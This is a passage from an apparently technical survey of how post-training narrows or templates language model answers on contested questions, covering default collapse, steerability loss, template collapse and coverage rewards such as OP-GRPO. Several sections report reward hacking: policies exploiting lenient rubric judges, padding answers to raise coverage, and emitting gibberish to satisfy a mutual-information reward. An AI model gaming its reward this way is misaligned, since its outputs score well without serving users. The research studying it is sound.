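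If residents split 60–40 over the toll, two chosen at random agree 52% of the time. A model that always supports the toll has *R* = 1/0.52, or about 1.9, and is too uniform. One that divides evenly has *R* = 0.96, which is slightly too varied, and gives the minority more than its share. A model that reversed the split to 40–60 would match the residents' level of diversity (*R* = 1) while misrepresenting their opinions.

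Over-diversity does occur. For solutions to programming problems, Skobelev and colleagues measured structural similarity instead of exact matches, and their four models had ratios between 0.74 and 1.64 before fine-tuning. At 0.74, the model's programs were only about three-quarters as similar to one another as human-written programs were. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved the ratio towards 1 from both directions. In their survey experiments, however, three of the same four models started out too uniform.

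They also prove that the difference between the model's chance of a match and the population's can't exceed $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$. A divergence of 0.01, for example, allows a difference of at most 0.1. A model that imitates a population closely enough will have nearly the same diversity, so designers who want distributional pluralism have reason to consider imitation before building a complicated reward.

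### Losing a default view and losing the ability to express it

These measurements all cover what a model says when nobody asks it for a particular view. A model that supports the toll by default may still write the councillor a convincing speech against it, in which case anyone who knows to ask can get the opposing view. But if the speech is half-hearted or ends up arguing for the toll, the model can no longer help the councillor.

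Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, call the first condition default collapse and the second steerability loss. They tested whether training that causes one also causes the other, using CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday dilemmas with two possible actions each. The dilemmas are built around six dimensions on which cultures differ, such as whether to put the group or the individual first and whether to tolerate or avoid uncertainty. One dilemma about uncertainty is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Neither action is wrong, so a model has no factual reason to refuse either.

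For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model towards each end of the scale, which makes twelve runs per model. They first used supervised fine-tuning, on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, and kept back about half of the questions for testing, including every question about work and family. Three tests followed:

- In the default test, the model chose an action without any instruction about values.
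- In the steering test, the prompt described one end of the scale and told the model to answer accordingly. A question counted as a success only if the model followed the instruction for both ends.
- In the recognition test, the model only had to identify which action fitted a described value, again for both ends.

The table gives Llama-3.1's average results over the twelve runs on questions that were not in its training data. The last column shows the effect of a further round of training, on recognition questions only.

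| Test | Before | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises the answer for both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The first figure must be 50% because the runs come in opposite pairs. After one-sided training, the model chose the trained action almost regardless of the instruction. The effect was just as strong for work and family, so the model had learned a general preference rather than a list of answers. On most of the questions where steering failed, the model also failed to recognise the opposing action. Less often, it recognised the opposing action but did not choose it.

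The loss was much smaller when the model answered in its own words. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral and 7 as full agreement with the requested side. When the model was told to argue for the side it was being trained against, its answers scored 6.28 before training and 5.12 at the end. The trained model could still argue for an option it almost never picked in multiple choice, though less strongly. For the councillor, this free-text result matters more than the multiple-choice one.

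### Preference training and disagreement among raters

Dierking and colleagues repeated the experiment with DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and with RLHF on Llama-3.1. With DPO, default collapse was almost complete at every setting, but steerability depended heavily on the penalty. With β converted to penalty strength, steerability stayed above 80% at β = 2 and fell below 25% at β = 0.05. Default collapse can therefore occur without a large loss of steerability, and a designer who tested only the default would not see the difference between these models.

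With RLHF, the share of default answers on the trained side rose from 52% at a penalty of β = 0.2 to 69% at β = 0.05 and 92% at β = 0.001. When the preferred answer was reversed on a random quarter of the training questions to introduce disagreement, this share still reached 93% at the weakest penalty, as high as with unanimous raters. The reward model had learned the majority's general preference and applied it to nearly every question, so the dissent was lost before policy training began. With 45% of the questions reversed, the share still reached 70%.

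The RLHF results on steering are less clear. In multiple choice, steerability fell faster with a weaker penalty. In free text, the score for following instructions, averaged over both sides, ended higher with the weakest penalty (5.38) than with β = 0.1 (4.31). The multiple-choice figures are harder to interpret because many of these models gave little probability to either answer letter. Stronger pressure towards one view reliably narrowed the models' default answers, but its effect on steering differed between multiple choice and free text.

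The formula for the ideal policy treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them. Dierking and colleagues included no training prompts where the model was rewarded for arguing the opposing side on request, and the model generalised from the prompts it had. The obvious precaution is to include requests for each side in the training data and reward faithful answers to them.

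### Getting the other side back

The recovery in the table supports that precaution. Dierking and colleagues trained the collapsed models to match actions with described values, without asking them to take a side. Steering rose above 90% after a few updates, while the default mostly stayed where one-sided training had put it. Free-text steering also recovered to slightly above its original level, although some retrained models produced many malformed answers.

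The quick recovery suggests that the first round of training made the opposing view hard to reach but didn't erase it. It doesn't prove that steering depends on recognition, because the two kinds of prompt had similar wording and practice on one may have carried over to the other. Each setting also had only one run. For designers who also want to change the default, the same paper proposes stance-distribution matching, which rewards a chosen spread of positions across answers.

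CDEval concerns values in everyday decisions. A second experiment came closer to political opinion, using 719 questions from Pew Research Center surveys on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans gave opposite answers. Before any of this training, Llama-3.1 took the liberal side on 82% of the test questions and followed instructions for both sides on only 46%. One-sided training reduced the latter figure to 31%, a much smaller fall than on CDEval, though it started much lower. Recognition training then raised it to 66%. Recognition improved from 13% to 33% during one-sided training even as steering got worse, so the close link between them on CDEval may not hold for political questions.

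There is an even larger gap between a model's knowledge of a view and its ability to express that view in the right proportion. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, for example, models kept returning the same one of several equally likely options. A model might correctly estimate for the council officer that 40% of residents oppose the toll, and write a good speech for any of them on request, but still support the toll in all hundred of its simulated interviews.

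## How covering many perspectives becomes a template

Comparing answers to the same question can't reveal template collapse. A model that gives every question much the same answer in different words can look diverse by most of the measures described so far.

### Variety that ignores the question

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, identified template collapse while training agents, here language models that work through a task in steps and write out their reasoning before acting. Researchers often monitor such training by tracking entropy, on the assumption that varied reasoning is healthy. Wang and colleagues object that total variety has two parts:

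$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X)$$

$X$ is the prompt and $Z$ is the text the model writes. $H(Z)$ is the entropy of the model's texts pooled across all prompts, and $H(Z\mid X)$ is the average entropy for a fixed prompt. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much we can learn about the prompt from the text. It is zero when the prompt has no effect on the probability of any text. The usual monitors track only $H(Z\mid X)$, which can stay high while $I(X;Z)$ falls to zero.

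The two parts define four regimes:

| | Text depends on the prompt | Text hardly depends on the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Varied for a fixed prompt** | Diverse reasoning | Template collapse |
| **Nearly the same each time** | Compressed reasoning | Low-entropy collapse |

Wang and colleagues regard diverse reasoning as the ideal, but for answers to contested questions, the ideal depends on the kind of pluralism. An Overton-pluralistic model can give the same answer every time it gets the same prompt, as long as its answers depend on the prompt. If it repeats one excellent survey of the toll debate, it falls under "compressed reasoning", but this is not a fault if its survey of the school uniform debate is different.

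### Four questions, one answer

Suppose people ask a model whether their city should charge drivers, ban plastic bags, require school uniforms or let bars close later. Two of its answers might read as follows.

> Requiring school uniforms raises economic, social, ethical and practical questions. It could save some people money and cost others more, and people disagree about whether it is fair.

> Charging drivers looks different from economic, social, ethical and practical perspectives. The financial effects are mixed, some groups would feel them more than others, and much depends on how the city enforces the rules.

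Replacing "requiring school uniforms" and "charging drivers" with "the policy" masks the topic, so either answer would fit any of the four questions.

Suppose the model has eight such wordings and uses each equally often for every question. The entropy for a fixed question is log<sub>2</sub> 8, or 3 bits. Pooling the masked answers to all four questions gives the same eight texts in the same proportions, so the total entropy is also 3 bits and the mutual information is zero. A second model has only two answers to each question, but it builds them from local facts and never reuses them for another question.

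| Model | Variety for a fixed question | Total variety | Dependence on the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template, topic masked | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Template, topic visible | 3 bits | 5 bits | 2 bits |
| Specific answers, topic masked | 1 bit | 3 bits | 2 bits |

If variety were measured one question at a time, the template model would be rated three times as diverse as the specific one. The middle row shows why masking matters. Identifying one question out of four takes exactly two bits, and the template supplies both just by naming its topic.

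A model can also start using a template gradually. Wang and colleagues prove that if a share α of a model's texts comes from a source that ignores the prompt, the mutual information falls to at most 1 − α times its former value. If the specific model began using a common template for 60% of its answers, its mutual information would fall from 2 bits to at most 0.8.

### Guessing the prompt from the text

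Nobody can calculate the mutual information of long texts exactly, so Wang and colleagues estimate it with a retrieval test. They take a batch of prompts and several texts written for each, and compute the probability the model assigns to each text after each prompt in the batch. The score is the share of texts that are most probable after their own prompt. If the texts don't depend on the prompts, the score falls to chance, which is 1.56% with 64 prompts. The test needs no second model. However, it would give a misleadingly high score to raw answers about public policy that all follow one template, as long as each names its topic.

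In training runs without countermeasures, the retrieval score dropped before the agents' success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, the best mutual-information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success. The entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14, so higher entropy went with slightly worse performance. A correlation of 0.39 is useful but modest, and there were exceptions. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, one way of selecting training data cut the mutual-information measure from 0.83 to 0.20 but raised the success rate from 12.9% to 16.8%.

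### When the reward barely separates the answers

Wang and colleagues trace template collapse to prompts on which all of a model's attempts earn similar rewards. They show that the part of the update that comes from the reward has a limited size:

$$\|g_{\text{task}}(x)\|\;\le\;C\,\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(R\mid X=x)}$$

Here *R* is the reward, and *C* reflects how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to a change in its weights. When responses to a prompt earn nearly the same reward, the variance is near zero and the reward has almost no effect on the update. The KL penalty and any entropy bonus are equally strong on every prompt, so they dominate instead. The policy then learns to be fluent and varied in general, without learning what this particular prompt calls for.

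To test the explanation, the researchers sorted Sokoban prompts by the variance of their rewards and trained four agents, each on one quarter of the prompts. The agent trained on the highest-variance quarter solved 21.1% of the puzzles and scored 0.95 on the mutual-information measure, compared with 11.0% and 0.73 for the agent trained on the lowest-variance quarter. Keeping only high-variance prompts during ordinary training raised the average success rate on four tasks by 6.9 percentage points with one common algorithm, but with GRPO it lowered success on one of the four.

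The experiment is better evidence that reward variance matters than that the KL penalty is to blame. An entropy bonus encourages variety of any kind, but a KL penalty pulls the policy towards a reference model whose texts depend on the prompt. The same paper argues that a policy close enough to its reference keeps a similar dependence, and in one of its comparisons, a KL penalty helped preserve the mutual-information measures.

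GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so even small differences in score can produce a full-sized update. If a judge model scores four stock answers differently only because it is inconsistent, that update trains the policy on noise.

All this evidence comes from the reasoning of agents that solve puzzles and mathematics problems, write programs or shop on simulated websites. None of the experiments involved a contested question, so applying the results to answers about tolls or uniforms is an inference. The rewards also differ. A puzzle reward mostly depends on whether the agent succeeds, so it neither rewards nor penalises templated reasoning in itself. A reward for perspectives evaluates the text directly, so it could penalise a template or encourage the policy to write one.

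### Learning the template from examples

Standard GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so it does not penalise a policy for repeating one answer across prompts. Whether the policy does this depends on which answers it already tends to write and which ones the reward favours.

Training data can teach a model the template before reinforcement learning begins. Language models asked for fiction repeatedly use a few stock elements, such as a character called Elias and a lighthouse. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) report in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* that Hamilton and Mimno traced this pattern to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. A developer who trains a model on a few thousand example answers, each with a paragraph per perspective, could easily create a similar habit.

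Such habits can persist even when the words change. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) defines a template as a sequence of parts of speech, four to eight words long in its tests, that recurs in a body of text. "Supporters say it would reduce congestion" and "Opponents fear it would hurt business" share only the words "it would", so a count of repeated phrases would miss that both follow the same sequence: plural noun, verb, pronoun, modal verb, verb, singular noun.

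Reinforcement learning can then favour one pattern over the others. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on mathematical texts. These included three sets of worked solutions in recognisable formats, two in different styles of program code and one in prose. They then rewarded the models only for correct final answers. Within one pass through the training questions, a 150-million-parameter model was writing almost exclusively in one format.

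Training did not always converge on the most common format or the most accurate one. At the start of one run, 62% of the answers used one code format and 28% used the other, but training converged on the second. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the first format in the pretraining data, training converged on the first instead, although its solutions had been less accurate at the start. Overall accuracy then fell. A stronger KL penalty preserved some of the prose solutions with little loss of accuracy.

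A policy that has seen several ways of presenting a debate could therefore settle on one, even if the reward doesn't depend on presentation. But the models in the experiment were tiny by current standards, and a solution in a fixed format can still solve its particular problem. The experiment is evidence that training standardises format, and we can infer less from it about whether the content also becomes interchangeable.

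### Paying for the layout

Some rewards include an explicit bonus for layout. Fu, Son and Bogunovic, for example, give one to lines that open with "In the perspective of". A policy can earn this kind of bonus the same way on every prompt, so it is one of the easiest parts of the reward to learn. The bonus doesn't measure whether the text after the opening fits the question. In *RAGEN-2*, some agents followed the required format almost perfectly while their reasoning depended little on the prompt.

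A fixed format may also narrow what follows it. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five chat models the same instructions with and without the markers that chat software puts around a user's message. The markers reduced diversity in 41 of 45 comparisons. In one test, 1,024 requests for a random news item produced mostly science stories with the markers and a broad mix of topics without them. The researchers suspect that models learn to associate the markers with a narrow range of answers. A set opening for each perspective might come to have the same effect, although the researchers tested formats in the prompt, not the answer.

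### Scores that accept generic statements

A coverage reward requires a way to check whether an answer contains a given perspective. With a lenient judge, or a score based on similarity of meaning, the stock answer's line about low incomes might count as covering the point that night staff have no bus.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured how often a judge model credits an answer with meeting criteria it doesn't meet. The researchers used GRPO to train a small model on medical and scientific questions. Each question had a list of criteria, and the judge decided which ones an answer met. Three stronger models then checked the judge's decisions. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With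 a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

In the largest group of the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria (32.9%), the answer met only part of a compound requirement. In another 21.1%, the answer matched the topic but did not make the specific claim, as in the toll example. In 16.6%, the answer made the main claim but left out the reason, contrast or qualification that the criterion also required. The mix of these mistakes was similar for both judges, so the better judge made fewer mistakes but still made every kind.

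Better judging did not solve the whole problem. With the strong judge, models that graded answers against the list of criteria preferred the trained policy, but models that graded without the list preferred the original. The answers improved mainly in completeness and on criteria that can be met just by including something, while correctness, relevance and conciseness declined. The questions were medical and scientific, but the same problem could arise with a list of perspectives, because almost all of its criteria can be met by mentioning something.

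Adding up scores for each criterion makes generic answers still more attractive. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that when the reward is a weighted sum, easy criteria can make up for a missed critical one. Suppose a designer gives the night staff's problem a weight of 3 and four general points a weight of 1 each. An answer with only the general points scores 4/7, or 0.57, while one that explains only the night staff's problem scores 3/7, or 0.43. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) also measures the share of an answer's content that is necessary and correct, to penalise padding.

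### Judges that favour the look of balance

A judge model that grades overall quality can favour templates even without a list. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models and three judge models on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, list formatting or vagueness. A vague answer makes many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. In the paper's example about the benefits of exercise, the specific answer explains that exercise reduces fat around the organs and so lowers the risk of diabetes, while the vague one lists weight, body composition, health and well-being. Like the stock answer about the toll, the vague answer touches on many aspects and explains none.

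On vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from the majority choice of human raters more than half the time. Across all five features, a feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices. The researchers suggest that vague statements go unpenalized in training data because they are harder to prove wrong. A sentence such as "there are valid points on both sides" is almost impossible to prove wrong.

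It is reasonable to suspect that judges reward the appearance of balance on political questions, but Bharadwaj and colleagues did not show this, because they tested vagueness on questions about language technology. If judges do, a policy could exploit the preference by not taking a position. Even a slight preference matters when the KL penalty is weak. Additional training on pairs in which the biased answer loses reduced the reward models' average disagreement with people only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

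### Does a fixed layout help readers?

A designer might reply that a predictable format helps readers and need not make the content uniform, as with recipes that list the ingredients before the method. Some evidence supports this defence. In the preference data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, when only one of two answers used list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. Reward models also favoured structure, and their choices differed from people's on this feature only about 15% of the time, the lowest rate of the five features examined. In the study by Stray and colleagues, the balanced answers that won approval from both sides all shared one layout.

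The defence applies to layout, which is the arrangement of an answer, and not to interchangeable content. Compare two sentences that could both appear under the heading "Economic effects":

- The policy could create costs for some groups and savings for others.
- Night staff would pay five times a week, because no bus runs when their shifts end.

Readers wouldn't notice if the first were moved to the answer about school uniforms, but the second would be out of place there, even without mentioning the toll. A hundred answers with identical headings can still depend strongly on their questions, because the mutual information between question and answer comes from the text under the headings.

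A layout can still do harm when it doesn't suit the question. The headings "economic", "social", "ethical" and "practical" would split the nurse's complaint into a cost, an effect on one group, an unfairness and a gap in the bus timetable, and a reader might not see that these form one argument. The result of the city's trial would have to go under one of the four perspectives, as if it were an opinion. A designer can reasonably allow a common layout for questions of the same kind, as long as the layout itself earns no reward.

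### Why not reward dependence on the question?

If templates lower the mutual information between questions and answers, an obvious remedy is to reward it. *UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tried something similar for mathematics. It put a strategy number from 1 to 5 before each problem and rewarded the model for solutions that were more probable under their own number than on average across all five. This rewards mutual information between the solution and the number for a fixed problem, whereas template collapse concerns the link between the answer and the question.

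In the method's best run with Qwen2.5-7B, at least one of five attempts was correct on 93.0% of the test problems, compared with 89.8% after training on correctness alone. But a common cause of failed runs was that the model produced a different kind of gibberish for each number. This fully satisfies the mutual-information reward, because the gibberish identifies the number. One run with Llama ended with a high mutual-information score and an accuracy of 1%.

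Shah and colleagues also observed less drastic shortcuts. Differences between strategies tended to reflect formatting or paraphrase, and one model distinguished some of its strategies by answering in Spanish, Chinese or programming syntax. The researchers tried comparing solutions by meaning instead of wording, but this made training unstable and sometimes produced incoherent text.

Rewarding answers for depending on the question would probably have the same weakness. In the four-question example, a policy could earn the full 2 bits of mutual information by adding a different nonsense word to each answer. Masking the topic wouldn't prevent this, or a subtler version in which the policy invents a survey figure for each city. Mutual information is safer as a warning sign than as a target, unless the reward also checks that the distinctive details are true and relevant.

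Banning the stock phrases is no better. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested this with overused character names in a study of 44,782 stories by 20 models. When they banned the names that a model was known to repeat, it began to repeat new ones, and the share of names found among real people fell by more than half. Their own method kept a running count of names across stories and used it to choose among the model's suggestions. The strictest version reduced the average chance that two characters shared a name from 7.3% to 0.4%. The running count worked because it compared each story with the others, and a designer looking for templates would likewise have to compare answers to different questions. But arguments are much harder to count than names, because the same empty point can appear in many forms.

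## Rewarding coverage of perspectives inside one answer

The most direct way to train for Overton pluralism is to list the views an answer should contain and reward the model for including them. Fu and colleagues did this with OP-GRPO, which uses GRPO to train small models on the sum of three rewards, for coverage, uniqueness and format. Whether such a reward teaches a model to represent real disagreement depends partly on who wrote the list and how a program decides that an answer contains a listed view.

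### Where the reference views come from

The reference views come from ValuePrism, a dataset introduced in *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). It contains about 31,000 short situations that people typed into an online demo of a model that makes moral judgements. GPT-4 listed the values, rights and duties that might bear on each situation, with a sentence explaining each. For example, in "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings", honesty counts against the lie and the friend's well-being counts in its favour. The dataset has 218,000 such entries, about seven per situation.

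People checked GPT-4's entries but did not write them. In a sample of a tenth of the data, all three annotators approved 91% of the entries. When Sorensen and colleagues asked crowdworkers to add anything missing, they made a suggestion only 0.35% of the time. A further check with 613 Americans from varied backgrounds found no significant differences between groups. This is good evidence that the entries are sensible, but weaker evidence that they are complete, because approving a consideration is much easier than thinking of a missing one. For example, someone who has never worked nights is unlikely to notice that a list of considerations about road tolls omits the time of the first bus. The researchers also warn that the data may be limited to the values of majority groups.

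The entries are also very general. The dataset contains 97,700 mentions of values but only 4,200 different labels, so each label appears 23 times on average, though some repetition is natural because a value like honesty matters in many situations. Most situations are described in a single phrase with no place or history, so the reference views can't include details like the result of a city's trial.

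Fu and colleagues rewrote each entry as a sentence beginning "In the perspective of", followed by its label and explanation. More than half of the situations had at least one redundant entry, often because a right and a duty expressed the same idea. To remove these, the researchers used a similarity model to flag possibly redundant pairs and had a language model, Qwen3-14B, judge each pair three times. They discarded situations with one or two entries left and had Qwen3-14B write new entries for those with three or four, so that every remaining situation had at least five. People reviewed and edited the additions. The share of situations without redundancy rose from 48.0% to 90.8%.

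Requiring at least five perspectives per answer is convenient for training, but the number isn't based on the questions. It teaches the model to treat every question as having at least five perspectives, even when the answer is settled. This doesn't necessarily create false balance, because all five perspectives can support the same conclusion.

### Deciding whether an answer contains a view

The policy learns to list perspectives, one sentence each, and then write a prose summary for the reader. The coverage reward depends only on the list.

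A similarity model scores each listed entry against each reference view. Fu and colleagues trained it on 15,328 triplets, each consisting of a perspective, a restatement of it and a different perspective on the same situation. Training moved the original perspective's embedding closer to the restatement's and further from the different perspective's.

The simplest rule would match each entry to its most similar reference. Several entries could then match the same one. Suppose a policy's list about the toll includes "it is unfair to low-paid workers" and "people on shifts would pay the most". Both are closest to the reference view about night staff, with scores of 0.82 and 0.79. OP-GRPO instead matches one to one, in four steps:

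1. It masks frequent words from the prompt, so that two sentences don't look alike just because both mention the toll.
2. It finds the highest score in the whole table of entries and references.
3. If that score is at least 0.70, it accepts the pair and removes both sentences from the table.
4. It repeats the search until no remaining score reaches 0.70.

The entry about low-paid workers takes the night-staff reference. The entry about shifts must match a different reference or go without credit.

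In a test where people paraphrased reference views, the system matched every paraphrase correctly 94.4% of the time. The original similarity model reached 90.9% with one-to-one matching and 72.8% without it. Accuracy was lower, at 86.7%, when there were at least as many entries as references, as happens when a policy writes a long list.

A more important difference from training is that the test uses paraphrases that express the same view as the reference, whereas a policy's own sentence may be vaguer than the reference or even contradict it in similar words. A list that called the charge both fair and unfair to night staff might also lose credit for repetition. The published test does not measure these errors.

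### Adding up the three rewards

OP-GRPO converts coverage into a reward in steps:

| Share of reference views covered | Coverage reward |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Under 20% | 0.3 |
| 20% to under 40% | 0.6 |
| 40% to under 60% | 0.9 |
| 60% to under 80% | 1.2 |
| 80% or more | 1.5 |

To measure uniqueness, the system groups entries that are too similar and divides the number of groups by the number of entries. The uniqueness reward is 0.3 if no entries repeat, 0.2 if the ratio is above 80%, 0.1 if it is above 60%, and zero otherwise. The format reward includes up to 0.1 for marking the two parts of the answer correctly, up to 0.05 for lines that follow the "In the perspective of" pattern, and up to 0.05 for reusing the perspectives' names in the summary. Near-duplicate lines reduce the format reward by 0.2, but not below zero.

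Suppose there are five reference views on the toll. Answer A lists four distinct entries, three of which match a reference. Answer B lists eight entries, of which four match a reference, two restate earlier entries, and two match nothing.

| | A | B, with the repeat penalty | B, without the repeat penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Uniqueness | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Format | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
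| **Total** | **1.7** | **1.6** | **1.8** |

Coverage alone would favour B. The full reward favours A, but only if the program recognises B's restatements as near-duplicate lines. If B words them differently enough, B wins. With only these two answers in the group, GRPO would give the winner an advantage of +1 and the loser −1 whichever answer wins, so a single result from the duplicate detector could reverse the direction of training.

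The steps also let an answer earn the maximum without covering every reference. With five references, covering four is enough, so the policy can omit whichever view is hardest to produce. In the toll debate, that would probably be the night staff's. With ten references, it can omit two.

The reward also doesn't measure validity, the share of an answer's perspectives that belong on the list. Irrelevant entries aren't penalized if they differ from one another, and they can increase the reward. If B added four distinct entries that matched no reference, its uniqueness would rise from 6/8 to 10/12, and its uniqueness reward from 0.1 to 0.2.

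Fu and colleagues scored coverage in steps to make training less sensitive to small fluctuations in similarity. This is a reasonable aim under GRPO, but steps also make more answers tie on coverage, and a slightly neater layout can then determine which of them training reinforces.

### Why coverage rewards lengthen answers

An extra entry never lowers coverage, so a policy can raise its score by adding guesses. Suppose each entry has a 15% chance of matching any given reference view. If we ignore the one-to-one rule, five entries would cover 56% of the views on average, ten would cover 80%, and twenty would cover 96%.

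Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with different weights on the uniqueness reward to see what it contributes. A separate classifier estimated how strongly the answers implied the reference views. The table gives the classifier's average score and the uniqueness score, first for situations with five reference views and then for those with ten.

| Weight of coverage to uniqueness | Coverage score | Uniqueness score |
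|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0 | 53.9 / 42.1 | 91.4 / 89.8 |
| 5 to 1 | 54.6 / 42.3 | 97.7 / 98.0 |
| 3 to 1 | 48.8 / 37.1 | 98.5 / 98.7 |
| 1 to 1 | 43.7 / 32.0 | 99.0 / 99.2 |

A small uniqueness reward reduced repetition without reducing coverage. Larger rewards had little further benefit and reduced coverage considerably. Coverage probably fell because the safest way to avoid repetition is to write fewer entries, since a list with one entry can't contain repeats.

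The small uniqueness reward also controlled length. After about 20 training steps, answers kept getting longer in the model trained without it, but stayed within a stable range in the model trained with it. The researchers call the growth reward hacking, and their interpretation is supported by the fact that the longer answers scored no higher on coverage. But about 90% of the entries still counted as distinct, so repetition probably doesn't explain all the extra text. Some of it may have been longer explanations or new entries that matched no reference.

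Their comparison of finished models is less reliable on length, because the OP-GRPO figures count only the summary and not the list before it. Three OP-GRPO models averaged between 314 and 349 tokens (words or pieces of words) by that count, while some prompted models averaged over 800.

### Getting the views from several models

A developer can also get a model to cover several views in one answer without reinforcement learning. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which six small models each write a comment on the user's question, and a larger model combines the comments into one answer. Each small model has had extra training on either news or social media text that is left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, with one model for each combination. The larger model needs no retraining, so the method works even with a commercial model whose weights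 are secret.

The same parts can serve the other kinds of pluralism. For a steerable answer, the larger model picks the comment that best reflects the requested perspective and builds on it. For a distributional answer, the larger model computes answer probabilities separately for each comment, and the system averages them, weighting them by each community's share of the population.

Feng and colleagues tested coverage on 3,132 ValuePrism situations, counting a value as covered if any sentence in the answer implied GPT-4's explanation of it. Coverage rose from 17% to 29% with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and from 19% to 36% with the 70-billion version. It fell slightly with the 7-billion version, perhaps because combining six comments is demanding. Simply prompting models to reflect diverse values did not reliably help, and often produced a rigid answer that moved from "on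 one hand" to "on the other" to a conclusion.

The main weakness is the final summary. Only about half of the comments were reflected at all in the finished answer, and about a third of its sentences contained nothing from them. If a city added a model trained on the night staff's views, the summary might still omit those views. The city would also need a body of text by night staff to train the model on, which probably doesn't exist. But a developer who does have such text can add one small model without retraining the rest. When Feng and colleagues added a model for Asian or African culture, the system's answers to international survey questions moved 5–7% closer to those of people in the countries concerned.

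### How well did the training work?

Fu and colleagues compared OP-GRPO with Modular Pluralism and several prompted models. The first results column below shows their own test, which used ValuePrism situations kept out of training. The second shows OvertonBench, an outside benchmark that compares answers with real people's views.

| System | Own test | OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 27.3 | 0.337 |
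| GPT-OSS-20B, prompted | 34.0 | 0.421 |
| Modular Pluralism, with Qwen3-14B | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2 | 0.441 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with OP-GRPO | 47.2 | 0.428 |

Training clearly improved Qwen3-8B on both tests and brought this small model close to GPT-5.4, a much larger OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. The trained model clearly led GPT-5.4 on the first test but not on the second, OvertonBench, where their scores of 0.428 and 0.441 are practically equal because the test has only 60 questions.

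Part of that lead probably comes from the trained model having seen thousands of examples of how ValuePrism describes values, rights and duties. The prompted models received an instruction to consider viewpoints "such as historical, technical, ethical, social, economic, and future-oriented". A good historical and technical survey would miss many of the references, which are mostly about considerations such as autonomy or honesty. Prompting for values, rights and duties would have made the comparison fairer.

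Fu and colleagues' OvertonBench scores cannot be compared with those from the original benchmark, because they changed the judge model's instructions. Under the original instructions, the judge estimates whether a person would feel that the whole answer represents their view. Under the new ones, it estimates whether the answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches the person's view. Fu and colleagues made the change because the original wording could favour answers that take that person's side. Their reason is fair, and they describe the result as an adjusted setting, but the change also suits a model trained to list perspectives.

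### Equal credit for every view

Each reference view counts equally toward coverage. In the toll debate, a passing remark about tourism would add as much to the score as the night staff's objection if both were on the reference list. The reward does not measure factual accuracy, so an answer could present the trial's result as one side's opinion without losing credit.

A designer could weight the views differently, but several easy views could still make up for a missing important one. It may be safer to cap the coverage reward until the answer includes the views the designer considers essential.

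Choosing these views requires evidence about particular groups, which is scarce. In their review of the field, Wu and Bodhwani found only four studies of Overton pluralism that met their standard for evidence about people's views. All four used the population as a whole, and none checked whether answers covered the views within a particular country or subgroup. A model could therefore do well in all four studies while regularly leaving out the views of people in the night staff's position.

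### Do answers to different questions look alike?

Fu and colleagues reworded their prompts in three styles and translated them into Chinese. Accuracy hardly varied between the styles, and the trained models still did better than prompted ones in Chinese. The researchers conclude that their models do not rely on fixed templates, but a model that gave every question the same general answer would also be unaffected by rewording. They report no comparison between answers to different questions.

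The two full answers the researchers publish give some reason for concern. One is about playing video games when there is no work to do, and the other is about stealing from a corrupt government to repay the people it robbed. Both list values first, then rights, then duties, which are ValuePrism's three categories, although the researchers did not require the models to use these categories during reinforcement learning. Both also include a right to privacy, which few people would raise about either situation. In both summaries, a sentence beginning "From the perspective of" is followed by one beginning "However, from the viewpoint of".

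Two examples can't show how common the pattern is, and each answer mentions its own subject. But every part of the training encourages the pattern. The references share a small set of labels, the example answers share a layout, and the format reward encourages both the opening phrase and the reuse of labels in the summary. The bonus for the opening phrase is at most 0.05 out of 2.0, so removing it might change little. The references have much more influence. If they contain nothing specific to a place, training gives the policy no incentive to mention a hospital or a bus timetable.

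### When a program can check the answers

Rewarding several answers at once is easier when there is a definite list of correct ones. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to give a set of *K* different answers in one response. If *A* is the set of answers and $\mathcal{Y}^*$ contains all the correct ones, the reward is the number of correct answers in the set:

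$$R(A,\mathcal{Y}^*)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[a_i\in\mathcal{Y}^*]$$

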